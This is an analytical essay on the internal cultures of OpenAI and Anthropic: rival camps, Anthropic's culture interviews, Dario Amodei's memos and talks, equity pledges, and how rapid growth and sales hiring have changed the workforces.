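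### Did people stay in their camps?

The camps often overlapped, and some of the most important figures belonged to two at once. Amodei said in an interview with Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI had held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that models would keep improving, almost without end, as they were given more computing power. The second was that scaling alone would not give a model good values, so someone had to work on safety as well. The first belief made him as much a capabilities researcher as anyone at the company.

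The two kinds of work were also hard to separate in practice. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams was developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of which of its attempts is better. The team first used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei then wanted to try the method on a system that could discuss human values. This safety project required a much better language model than any that existed, so he joined forces with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT. The method later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. Hao lists it among several commercial successes that began as safety projects, along with code generation and the "scaling laws" that predict how much better a model gets as it grows.

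The Safety camp made much of what the Startup camp sold. This doesn't fit well with the picture of rival camps, though it does make their resentment easier to understand.

Others moved between camps or had ties to more than one. Ilya Sutskever backed the push for scale and later helped to lead Superalignment. Hao told Hendrix that Sutskever increasingly came to think the fearful side was right as he became convinced that superintelligence was near. Geoffrey Irving, a research lead in OpenAI's Safety clan, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling language models. Brockman clearly belongs in the Startup camp, but according to the *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, he had taken an interest in effective altruism years earlier through Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. The division into camps also has a large gap because it can't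 place Altman, the chief executive. After all her interviews, Hao told Scientific American that it was really hard to work out whether he believes in AGI's promise and peril or just finds the beliefs useful.

Some fights had little to do with the camps. Amodei and Brockman clashed over the language models although both wanted to scale them up. There were also divisions within the camps. When the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger resigned in May 2024, she warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by setting them against one another. Goldman took her to mean OpenAI's own teams on ethics, safety and governance. After the board dismissed Altman in 2023, hundreds of employees threatened to leave unless he came back, which is hard to reconcile with a workforce split into three hostile camps.

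Much of OpenAI's Safety clan left in 2020 to start Anthropic, and if the conflict had come down to a few personalities, it should have ended then. Instead, new people joined the clan through the same forums and funders, and the same arguments resumed over computing power and releases, which is strong evidence for the camps. By the spring of 2024 another group was leaving, and dozens of people at OpenAI were still working on safety. So the camps look more like positions that the company keeps creating than like fixed groups of people. Someone has to argue for delaying a release and someone for launching it, and a scientist may switch sides between 2019 and 2023.

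### One company, and largely one reporter

Most of what outsiders know about the camps comes from Hao. She spoke to ten current and former employees for the *Atlantic* article, and her book draws on more than 260 interviews, according to Big Think. But OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after her first profile of it, and later withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its headquarters, according to The Nation (2025). Her sources were therefore mainly people willing to talk without the company's approval. They probably had more complaints than the average employee, since contented employees who never thought about clans had less reason to talk to her.

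Goldman and Axios support her, but they were writing during crises, when any company looks divided. Shevlane's thesis is better corroboration. He finished his interviews before ChatGPT was released, and he was studying how AI researchers share their work, not looking for factions. He still found that GPT-3 involved different parts of OpenAI as a research project and as a product, and that these parts wanted opposite kinds of publicity. He also found researchers inventing the product, which fits the idea of rival camps less well.

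None of this shows that other labs divide in the same way. OpenAI began as a charity and later added a business, which Hao says is why it hired two kinds of idealist with incompatible expectations. A company that had sold products from the start would have made fewer promises that its staff could feel it had betrayed. Competition for chips should exist at every lab, since none has as many as its researchers want. Whether that competition produces rival camps probably depends on whether the people competing also disagree about the company's purpose. Anthropic's founders chose one another partly because they agreed about that.

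## The view that a worried leadership sets the culture

Some writers think nearly everything distinctive about Anthropic comes from its founders' shared fear of AI. On this view, the founders spread that fear to thousands of employees by choosing whom to hire and by talking about it constantly. This differs from the account of rival camps, in which people's outlook depends on their job. If the founders shape everyone's outlook, an accountant at Anthropic should think about AI more like Dario Amodei than like an accountant at another software company.

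The three-part picture also has a few worried people in charge, but everyone else in it has other concerns. If Anthropic's founders have spread their outlook through the company, there should be little such division there, or it should be between long-serving staff and recent hires.

Two articles from 2026 make the case in the most detail. Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati profiled Amodei for *The Information* in August. *The Washington Post* published "Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future" in November, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes long passages from it. The Post's reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, including several current or former employees.

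### What Amodei told his staff in 2022

The Post's most useful evidence is an internal memo it found in court records. Amodei wrote in the memo in 2022, a year after founding Anthropic, that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance that AGI would lead to humanity's "destruction or permanent stunting". He added that truly capable AI seemed "more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons".

Amodei wrote the memo to his own employees, at a company with no product to advertise, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing. It may still have been useful inside the company, because employees who think their work could decide whether humanity survives have a good reason to work hard and stay.

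His later estimates are similar. In The Information's profile, he predicts a 25 percent chance that AI's development will go "really, really badly". In June 2026 he put the chance of civilization collapsing at 10 to 25 percent, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), an interview summary on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The three figures describe different disasters, so they don't show whether he has become more or less worried. But he has kept giving alarming numbers as his company has grown from a few dozen people to one of the most valuable in the world. One fund manager who had met with Anthropic told The Information that some of his fellow investors wished Amodei would "stop scaring everyone".

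In The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, published in June 2026, Kate Aronoff argues that Amodei is a chief executive like any other and wants what they all want, which is to write his own rules. He had just published a plan for regulating companies like his, along with a warning that their products could threaten humanity. Aronoff, who normally covers climate change, found his warnings familiar. Her argument is a stronger reason to discount public statements, which make the product sound powerful and its maker indispensable, than to discount a private memo from 2022. A belief can also be both sincere and profitable, as Amodei's seems to be.

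### Choosing people who already agree

Anthropic's main filter for job candidates is a "culture interview". According to former employees and an archived copy of the company's careers page from May 2022, even applicants for back-office and policy roles had to take it. Daniela Amodei has said that the company has held these interviews "since day one".

In the Anthropic job interviews that Mills (2026) describes in *Scoop*, an Axios article, an employee nominated for the task works from suggested questions without a full script. Candidates talk about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered only a general question about safety decisions that might cost revenue, perhaps because each interviewer words it differently.

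One candidate described the interview on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum. They had answered that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. Most companies would be pleased to hear that, but the candidate wrote that "the interviewer didn't seem to like that answer." This is a single anonymous post, and the writer was guessing at the interviewer's reaction.

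In spring 2026 Anthropic turned down a candidate after the culture interview. A hiring manager then texted the candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", and the Post reviewed a screenshot of the text. According to *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), a retelling of the Post's story in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報), the company had sent the candidate two of Amodei's long essays as required reading, and interviewers ask applicants what they think of his ideas. The essays were probably *Machines of Loving Grace*, on how AI could improve life, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, on how it could go wrong. Sing Tao compares the questioning to a test of doctrine and the company to a medieval monastery. These comparisons go well beyond the hiring manager's joke, and it is fairly ordinary to ask applicants to read what the chief executive has published.

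The interview makes it harder to tell how much the leaders influence anyone. If Anthropic hires people who already fear AI, its staff will share Amodei's views whether or not he persuades them. This probably explains much of the agreement in the early years. Nolan reports that most of the first employees came from the AI safety community and that many also came from effective altruism, so they had read the arguments about AI's dangers long before they read Amodei's memos.

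An interview like this is also less useful once people know the questions. On Blind, candidates have been discussing the stock price question since at least 2025. Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or practice interviews with engineers from top AI companies, according to Bloomberg reporting that Mills cites. The founder of one coaching company said that spending a few thousand dollars made sense if it added $200,000 to a salary. Anyone who has paid for that advice knows not to admit that they'd mind the shares becoming worthless. So the interview is probably least effective at screening out people who want the money when there is the most money to be made.

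### Essays, memos and "Vision Quests"

Every two weeks Amodei talks to the whole company for about an hour. Staff call the meetings "Dario Vision Quests", a name he resisted at first because it sounded psychedelic. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, October 2026), Amodei says he stands up with a three- or four-page document, covers anything from product strategy to geopolitics, and then answers questions. A large fraction of the company attends in person or by video. Between meetings he answers questions and writes about what he has been thinking in his own Slack channel.

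Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic had become too big for him to weigh in on every technical and product decision, so he concentrates on making sure that people like working there, understand the mission and aren't working against one another. According to The Information, he leaves pay, reorganizations and most of the organization chart to his sister. A major investor in Anthropic said, "He's more of a religious leader than he is a CEO."

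Amodei was already writing memos at OpenAI, often at home on a computer he kept off every network, and he gave colleagues printed copies because he worried about foreign spies. The memos' subject matter has widened since then. The Post reports that people inside Anthropic treat three beliefs as obvious: that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that America has to hold back China's work on AI, and that Claude may have some form of consciousness. Only the first has much to do with the fear of extinction, and it can be as much a reason to build AI as to worry about it. If these are the views Amodei passes on, "worried" is too narrow a word for them, because they also include a position on foreign policy and an opinion about Claude's moral status.

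Amodei also influences people by taking an interest in their work. Senior executives told The Information that he is like a lighthouse, and that whatever he pays attention to gets a lot of focus. In summer 2026 he took an interest in a team of economists who were estimating the effects of a "singularity", the point at which AI systems begin to automate invention beyond human control. By their rough formula, a slow singularity might add half a percentage point to American economic growth and leave employment more or less intact, while a fast one might add four points and raise unemployment sharply. Amodei told them that this matched what he already thought. The economists may have been right, but a team that knows the chief executive's opinion before it starts work has to make an effort to reach a different one.

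Leadership may also influence staff less obviously, through Claude itself. The Information reports that Anthropic employees rely heavily on Claude when making decisions. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that describes how the company thinks Claude should behave, so employees who ask it for advice are consulting a system trained on their employer's principles. Nobody seems to have studied whether this changes what staff think.

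Anthropic's leaders could be candid with staff more easily when the company was small. In early March 2026, during a dispute over what the US military could do with Claude, Amodei told staff on Slack that part of the trouble was his refusal to donate to Donald Trump or give him "dictator-style" praise. The message soon reached the press. Semafor thought he had little need to write a memo that "would no doubt leak", because everyone at the company already knew from his public protest how he felt. In the same article, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said he didn't want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model that might have picked up a "policy bias" from Anthropic's constitution, culture and people. Michael was on the other side of the dispute, but he plainly believed that Anthropic's leaders had shaped its product as well as its staff.

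The comparison with religion comes up often. Matthew d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, writes of the company's "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse that he thinks it is bringing closer. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also warns against treating AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He complains that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction.

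Some of the likeness to a sect is real. Anthropic has regular sermon-like talks, recommended texts, an entrance examination and a collective name for staff, "Ants". But staff make fun of their leader more than most sects would tolerate. They gave the talks a silly title, and some joke that Amodei's fixation on Sam Altman is "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Altman's Twitter handle. A person close to Amodei also told The Information that anyone could argue with him on Slack and he would respond "in good faith as a peer". A friend would be expected to say that, but Ivan Vendrov, who was unhappy at the company and left, also remembers the leaders as very responsive to criticism.

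Anthropic's leadership listens less to outsiders. Investors complained to The Information that Amodei ignored advice about serious threats to the business, even from experienced technology executives. Few people close to the company could name anyone who influenced him apart from his wife and the other co-founders. When a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, like those Microsoft and Facebook had run in their boom years, Amodei refused on the grounds that the stakes were "more existential". During the World Cup, Anthropic ran a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones. The Information calls the resulting mentality "bunkerlike" and says it confuses outsiders and makes employees intensely loyal.

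### Promising to give the money away

Amodei has repeatedly promised to give away 80 percent of his wealth. Early recruits heard about a similar promise before they started. In late 2022 a recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov said yes, though he was unsure whether the job depended on his answer.

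The pledges are the most concrete sign that the founders mean what they say about money, since it would be odd for someone who only wanted to get rich to promise away most of a fortune. They also set an example that a new employee would find awkward not to follow. But by Fortune's figures, each co-founder's stake is worth nearly $29 billion, so one who gave away 80 percent would still have almost $6 billion.

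An employee who has pledged two-thirds of their stock to causes they care about has a charitable reason, as well as a personal one, to want the share price to rise. They may find it easier to defend a decision that brings in revenue, because they can honestly say that most of the money isn't for them. In the culture interview, Anthropic asks people whether they could bear to see the stock go to zero. Someone with a pledge would have to accept that loss on behalf of the charities as well.

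### What a junior employee saw in 2022 and 2023

Vendrov's memoir is the best account of what it was like to be led by worried people. He worked at Anthropic from about October 2022 to May 2023. When he arrived, the company had about forty people in an office building in San Francisco's financial district. He wrote very little down at the time, so his dialogue gives only the gist of what people said. He also warns that emotionally intense moments are overrepresented, partly because they are easier to remember and partly because telling them doesn't break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

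Vendrov was leaning toward a two-month contract at OpenAI when the co-founder recruiting him took him into his office for a casual talk about how to make AI go well. Vendrov said that the government would do nothing until it was far too late. The co-founder told him that he was wrong, that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that he spoke to them regularly. "They trust me," he said. Vendrov thinks that was when he decided to join. The feeling of being close to people who mattered apparently won him over more than any argument about extinction did.

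Anthropic once brought in a chef for an evening of unlimited sushi. The next day a co-founder posted on Slack that it had made him uncomfortable. "We're not here to get rich and eat caviar," he wrote, adding that he would rather they served rice and beans. He was telling the whole office what kind of people they were supposed to be. But someone at Anthropic had thought the sushi was a nice idea, and the kitchen kept stocking what Vendrov calls the best croissants in the country.

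At the awkward lunch, in an office of only a few dozen people, Vendrov's teammate denied that everyone was there because of existential risk. But the colleague who made the claim had felt able to speak for the whole table. The founders' outlook had spread far enough by then that people assumed their colleagues were worried unless someone corrected them.

Vendrov had more trouble with the work itself. The customer-support projects disappointed him, and he didn't see how Anthropic's research on making assistants helpful, honest and harmless would carry over to much more powerful systems. His colleagues were brilliant and he couldn't win an argument with them, so he told himself to be more open-minded and suppressed his doubts. In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy. When he complained to his manager that he never got to work on what he believed in, the manager advised him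 to work longer hours so that he could do both.

By then Vendrov was losing sleep over the danger of AI that did exactly as powerful people told it, which hardly features in Amodei's memo. The leaders mostly feared AI that escaped human control. Someone on Twitter had asked why OpenAI and Anthropic had both given their assistants the personality of a "traumatized bureaucrat". Vendrov thought it was because corporate customers and governments wanted to buy a hard-working, risk-averse servant, and he imagined a totalitarian state run by a billion of them.

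Vendrov worked for the leaders and stayed silent for a few months, but he didn't come to agree with them. This is some evidence against the idea that a strong culture replaces what people think. He may be unusual, though, because people who came to agree with the founders would have had less reason to leave and write a memoir about it.

Kevin Roose visited Anthropic shortly after Vendrov's account ends, spending several weeks there for an article that *The New York Times* published in July 2023. The company then had about 160 employees and was preparing to release its second model, Claude 2. The dominant theme was dread, although Roose had expected to hear about the wonderful things AI would do. He compared himself to a food writer sent to a fashionable restaurant where the kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. One employee regularly had trouble falling asleep because of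 AI. Over lunch, another put the chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade at 20 percent, close to the figure in Amodei's memo from the year before.

Anthropic had invited Roose in just before a product launch, and its staff knew they were talking to a reporter. Worried engineers are good publicity for a company that markets itself as careful, and Roose did find their anxiety oddly reassuring. But Vendrov describes much the same mood among people who weren't talking to a reporter. Both accounts also date from when the company was small and most of its staff came from the same few communities, so they can't show whether the founders could spread their fears to people who didn't already share them.

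### Whether shared purpose keeps safety first

Amodei argues that he spends so much time on culture because a company whose people share a purpose doesn't have to fight over it. In the February podcast, he said that people at some other AI companies, which he didn't name, work against one another. He said Anthropic had done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect", of holding together and making everyone feel the mission, and that everyone there trusted the others to be there for the right reason.

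The argument has some force. When OpenAI broke its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team, the team could appeal only to executives with other priorities. Sales staff who also expect safety to come first should be less likely to treat a delay as another department's victory. Employees who have heard the chief executive make the same promise every two weeks are also well placed to notice when he breaks it. Amodei repeated the promise at the stock market listing in November 2026, saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control.

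People at Anthropic still disagree. In 2025 its researchers worried that the Claude 4 models might be especially good at helping someone make biological weapons, so the company built classifiers, AI filters that flag conversations on the subject. They were expensive to run and often flagged harmless conversations. The finance team complained that they were reducing profit margins, and Amodei replied that they were necessary for safety, according to a person who spoke to The Information. The finance staff had presumably sat through the same talks as everybody else, but they still worried about margins. So the classifiers survived because Amodei was worried and in charge, rather than because of a shared culture, which would be more likely to outlast a change of leader.

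Some former employees think the shared purpose has a worse effect. One who left in 2026 told the Post that a pervasive attitude at Anthropic was "We're going to put on our capes" and be the responsible ones. On this view, the company would gain great power, but "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". In the Post's summary, people there believe that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world.

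This is a serious objection because such reasoning has no obvious stopping point. A company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can justify almost any step that keeps it ahead of them, and the more frightening AI seems, the stronger the justification becomes, so fear that was supposed to slow the company ends up speeding it up. Another former employee told The Information that staff saw their work as a "once-in-a-civilization opportunity to really seize this moment", which doesn't sound like someone looking for reasons to slow down. Weinberg recalls in *Anthropic’s Elevator Problem* that Jaan Tallinn, who invested early in Anthropic, has repeated a friend's remark that a group small enough to fit in an elevator will decide the world's future. People who believe that will very much want to be part of the group.

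Amodei's defenders reply that somebody is going to hold this power and that his principles are real. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a political nonprofit that Anthropic backs, told The Information that people could argue about whether Amodei's principles were the right ones, but that he didn't think Amodei was "cynical or expedient". The former employee who talked about capes didn't accuse anyone of cynicism either, but complained that sincere people had stopped asking whether they should be trusted. The memo and the pledges mostly provide better evidence of sincerity, which doesn't answer that complaint.

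### What growth has done

If Anthropic had 160 employees in mid-2023 and more than 5,000 in November 2026, at most about one in thirty of its current staff was there when Roose visited. The recent growth may have surprised the company's leaders. In August 2026 The Information put the headcount at more than 3,000 and reported that executives didn't plan to increase it much, because they didn't want to lay people off once Claude could do more of the work.

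Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Some people now wonder whether that culture can survive at a public company. The day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, among them Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned over safety in September. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Anthropic used to recruit from those circles. If they turn against it, the company will have to hire more people who have thought little about AI risk and teach them what earlier recruits already believed.

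Anthropic's leaders deny that anything essential has changed. At the listing, Daniela Amodei joked about the company, "Some might say weird," and then told the audience that its "safety-first" culture set it apart from other technology companies. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision. These statements are weak evidence because the company could hardly have said anything else that month. But five unnamed sources, at least three of whom have left, can't establish what 5,000 people think.

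Dario Amodei seems to have had doubts as well. In August 2026, a source told Mills that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Six months earlier, he had said on the podcast that everyone at Anthropic had faith in everyone else's reasons. Two former employees also said that interviews in their time hadn't included the question about the stock going to zero. If they are right, Anthropic added it as its shares were becoming valuable enough to attract people for the money alone.

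## The view that labs have become ordinary technology companies

On a third view of the labs' culture, growth has made their workforce much like a bank's. The head of a bank assumes that most applicants want the salary, and would be puzzled by Amodei's doubts about why people were joining Anthropic. The labs' founders may be as frightened as they claim, but they now employ thousands of people who regard the lab as a good job in technology. Those people bring habits from their previous firms, and in time the lab behaves like those firms.

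There is fairly good evidence that the labs' workforces have come to resemble those of ordinary technology companies, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the labs now make decisions as those companies do.

### An engineer's year at OpenAI

*Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) is an account of the company by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who liked working there. He had previously founded a software company, Segment, and was at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025. The company had a little over 1,000 people when he arrived and more than 3,000 a year later, when he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues.

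He writes that everything breaks when a company grows that fast, from reporting lines to hiring. Nearly every leader was doing a drastically different job from two or three years before, and he attributes about 70% of leaders' departures to that alone. Outsiders tend to suspect a dispute over safety when leaders depart. His figure is a guess, though, and he joined OpenAI in the same spring that a group of safety staff was leaving, so he mostly knew the company after they had gone.

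French-Owen compares the early OpenAI to Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. In his account, OpenAI began as a group of scientists and tinkerers who happened to produce a hugely popular consumer app, and it then wanted to sell to governments and large businesses. He thinks that the longer people have been there, the more they see it as a research lab or a non-profit working for good. Hao divides people into camps by what they want from the company, whereas French-Owen attributes much of the difference to when they joined. He also noticed that research, product and sales staff worked on very different timescales, so both accounts can be right.

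Many of OpenAI's engineers came from Meta, and French-Owen thought the company resembled early Meta, with a blockbuster app, immature infrastructure and a desire to move quickly. The newcomers also brought technical habits, and OpenAI's engineers built their own version of TAO, a Meta data system.

The work he describes resembles that of an ambitious start-up. In early 2025 he joined a team at OpenAI building Codex, a coding agent. About eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two sales and marketing people and a product manager finished it in seven weeks, working until 11 or midnight most nights. A friend joked that OpenAI "runs on twitter vibes". Everyone measured success in paid subscriptions, which surprised him because he had always sold to businesses.

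French-Owen attributes even OpenAI's secrecy to an ordinary cause, outside scrutiny. He regularly read news about the company that it hadn't yet announced to its own staff. He couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and OpenAI guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. In 2018, by contrast, Amodei had pushed for secrecy there for safety reasons.

French-Owen disagrees with OpenAI's critics about safety. He says a large number of people were developing safety systems, more than a reader of LessWrong might guess. Some people worked on the risk that AI will seek power or rapidly improve itself, but most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, political manipulation, help with biological weapons, and hidden instructions that hijack a model. Apart from the weapons, much of this list could describe the work of a social network's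 safety department. He adds that OpenAI published little of its safety work and should publish more. The lack of publications would make it hard for outsiders to judge how much work there was.

His memoir is good evidence about the product engineers but weaker evidence about anyone else. He was open to going back, which gave him a reason to be kind, although he complains freely about the code. Some of what he describes is strange for a company of 3,000 people. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, he learned there wasn't one. Researchers behaved like "mini-executives" who chose their own problems, and one minor feature of Codex cost as much in chips as Segment's entire infrastructure.

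### Why people who build AI might not think much about it

The user who was baffled that staff ignore their bosses' talk of extinction had asked whether some taboo kept colleagues from discussing it. The OpenAI employee who posts as leogao argues in comments on LessWrong that no taboo is needed to explain this, because leaders find it very hard to make employees believe anything in particular. Leogao thinks the average Amazon employee, for example, probably has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones. In leogao's account, people avoid projects they think are doomed and are drawn to fashionable ones, but otherwise care about money, pleasant colleagues, their families and their houses.

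Keeping a common culture takes constant effort once a company has more than about ten people, leogao argues, and a company that hires only people who already agree has far fewer candidates. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year leogao had been there, and recruits from the same former employer found one another and formed "little googletowns and amazontowns". French-Owen, for example, describes engineers from Meta rebuilding the systems they knew.

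The culture also depends on who joins and who stays. According to leogao, many people who fear existential risk refuse to work at OpenAI, and those who do join and care a great deal often become stressed and leave. Most left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. As far as leogao knew, only the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner could be said to have lost his job for acting on such beliefs, and the circumstances were complicated.

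Another user replied that OpenAI once employed many people with strong views on safety, so if such people now refuse to join and those inside feel pushed aside, the company has in effect filtered them out. This seems right about the history. It is compatible with leogao's description of the present, but it makes OpenAI responsible for the indifference, because the company would have sidelined its worried staff, which Amazon never did to the believers in drones.

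The comparison with drones is also weak because a failed drone project won't hurt the people who work on it, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill AI engineers along with everyone else. A third user replied that being affected by something is different from acting on it. Plenty of people know that a danger could ruin their lives and still don't form a considered opinion about it, let alone give up a salary over it.

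All of this is one employee's impression of colleagues. Staff surveys and protests are a better guide to how many of them worry. The argument about growth is easier to check because the labs' headcounts are partly public.

### From forty people to 5,300

Anthropic had about forty employees when Vendrov joined in late 2022 and about 160 when Roose visited the following summer. By the end of 2024 it had roughly 940.

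Reports in autumn 2026 disagreed about Anthropic's current headcount. In October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, put it at more than 3,500, linking to *The Wall Street Journal*. A month later Nolan put it at more than 5,000. The registration filing that Anthropic had to submit before selling shares to the public supports the larger number. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which also takes the 2024 figure from the filing. The lower number was probably out of date.

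Fewer than one in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 could have joined before 2025, even if nobody had left since the end of 2024. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at the company for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). That is plausible, since the company had tripled in size within a year. If French-Owen is right that long service is what makes people see a lab as a research institution, very few Anthropic employees have been there long enough to see it that way.

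The new staff joined an established business. Anthropic's twelve-month revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. By 2026 applicants no longer had to take the company's future largely on faith, as they had in 2022, and they could have good reason to join even if they had no interest in the future of humanity.

Visitors can still get a different impression. In *Notes on Anthropic*, Manthorpe describes a private event for policymakers in Westminster where the guests asked one another why they were there. He found the company haphazard compared with slick lobbyists such as Waymo's, but meant this as a compliment, because he sensed people racing ahead with a shared mission. He expects this to change as Anthropic grows. However, a company can also feel like a start-up because most of its staff are new.

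### What Anthropic found when it studied its own staff

In October 2026 Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI's effects on jobs inside the company. It combined personnel records, logs of how staff used Claude, measures of output, calendars, staff surveys, internal messages and interviewers' scorecards on applicants. It also drew on long interviews with 17 employees, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

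Technical staff fell from 61% of Anthropic's workforce to 56%. According to 凤凰网, the study attributes this to business departments naturally expanding as a company grows, and to coding tools that now let non-technical employees build their own software. At September's headcount, the latest figure would mean about 2,300 people in non-technical jobs, including lawyers, finance staff, administrators and salespeople. That is far more than Anthropic's entire workforce in 2023. But technical staff are still the majority, and their number has grown too.

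A larger change was the decline in junior employees, who fell from 21% of technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of new technical hires to 9%. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers reported hiring fewer people because of AI. The study doesn't connect this to culture, but it probably contributes to the "googletowns", because senior engineers bring more habits from other companies than graduates, who learn how to work from their first employer.

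Wilmers and colleagues also report more sales closed per salesperson, more contracts processed and more code written per employee. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, which rules out the possibility that the best workers simply adopted the tools first. The evidence is less convincing for sales, because demand for Anthropic's products was growing so fast in the same months that almost any salesperson would have closed more deals. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year before.

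Researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a study in which its product makes its own staff much more productive is useful advertising. The parts about culture are less open to this suspicion, because investors have no obvious reason to be impressed that technical staff are a smaller share of the company, or that one employee complained of an "eternal pressure" to work at top speed and hand every task to Claude.

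Even if most of Anthropic's staff have ordinary motives, they work in a way that few other companies have tried. By August 2026, the AI agents they directed worked six hours for every hour worked by a person. One engineer compared the job to minding children who all want attention at once. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and people who had been there for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. The study describes private work, in direct messages and unrecorded meetings, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged".

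### How many do research and how many sell

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish the share of its staff who do research. Anthropic's 56% is the share of "technical" staff, which also includes people who build products, run data centres and keep the systems secure. The best available substitute is the companies' job postings. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the labs' open roles in early March 2026 and compared them with the year before. "Go-to-market" is the industry's term for sales and related jobs.

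| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Of these, technical roles helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | – | 12% | – | 7% |

Sales was the largest category of job openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had two and a half times as many openings in sales as in research, and OpenAI had four times as many. Google DeepMind's job advertisements provide almost no information about sales, because Google already has a sales force.

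These figures count vacancies, and Denain and Hutcheson warn against treating them as a count of staff. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none. The figures probably also understate research hiring, since labs recruit the most sought-after researchers by approaching them directly. They show that, in one month, the two companies wanted to grow mostly in sales.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimates in *How many employees does Anthropic have?* that 36.3% of Anthropic's current staff work in sales and marketing, 34.5% in finance and operations, and only 29.1% in engineering. This conflicts badly with Anthropic's own figure for technical staff, and the company's personnel records are the better source. Revelio's three categories have no obvious place for research scientists. Revelio also gives a median salary of $14,000 for Anthropic staff in sub-Saharan Africa, which suggests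 that its estimate may include contractors or people who only claim a connection with the company.

The line between technical and commercial work has also blurred. Many of the new sales jobs have titles such as "forward deployed engineer" or "solutions architect", and involve writing software inside a customer's business so that the customer will use more AI. At OpenAI, such jobs made up most of the go-to-market openings. People in these jobs may think like engineers while depending on customers to renew their contracts.

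We mostly don't know how these people see their work. Engineers and researchers leave labs and write about them, but account managers rarely seem to. French-Owen mentions the Codex team's two go-to-market staff only when praising them along with everyone else. Anthropic's study describes how non-technical staff use Claude. One administrative assistant, for example, built an agent to manage calendars and sort email, and said the team was turning to higher-level coordination and planning. The study doesn't cover what these staff believe about AI's dangers. In the three-part picture, commercial staff think about customers and the share price, but outsiders seem to have inferred this from job titles. It may well be true, but a salesperson who joined because they were frightened of AI would have the same title and targets.

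### Whether an ordinary workforce makes an ordinary company

To support the view, leogao also asks whether the average Waymo employee has extremely strong beliefs about self-driving cars. Most presumably don't, but Waymo still builds self-driving cars. A few people chose that goal, and others, such as payroll staff, can work toward it without believing in it. So a company can still follow its founders' mission even if its workforce is indifferent to it.

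For example, Amodei kept the biological-weapons filters despite the finance team's complaints. A more ordinary executive would probably have decided differently.

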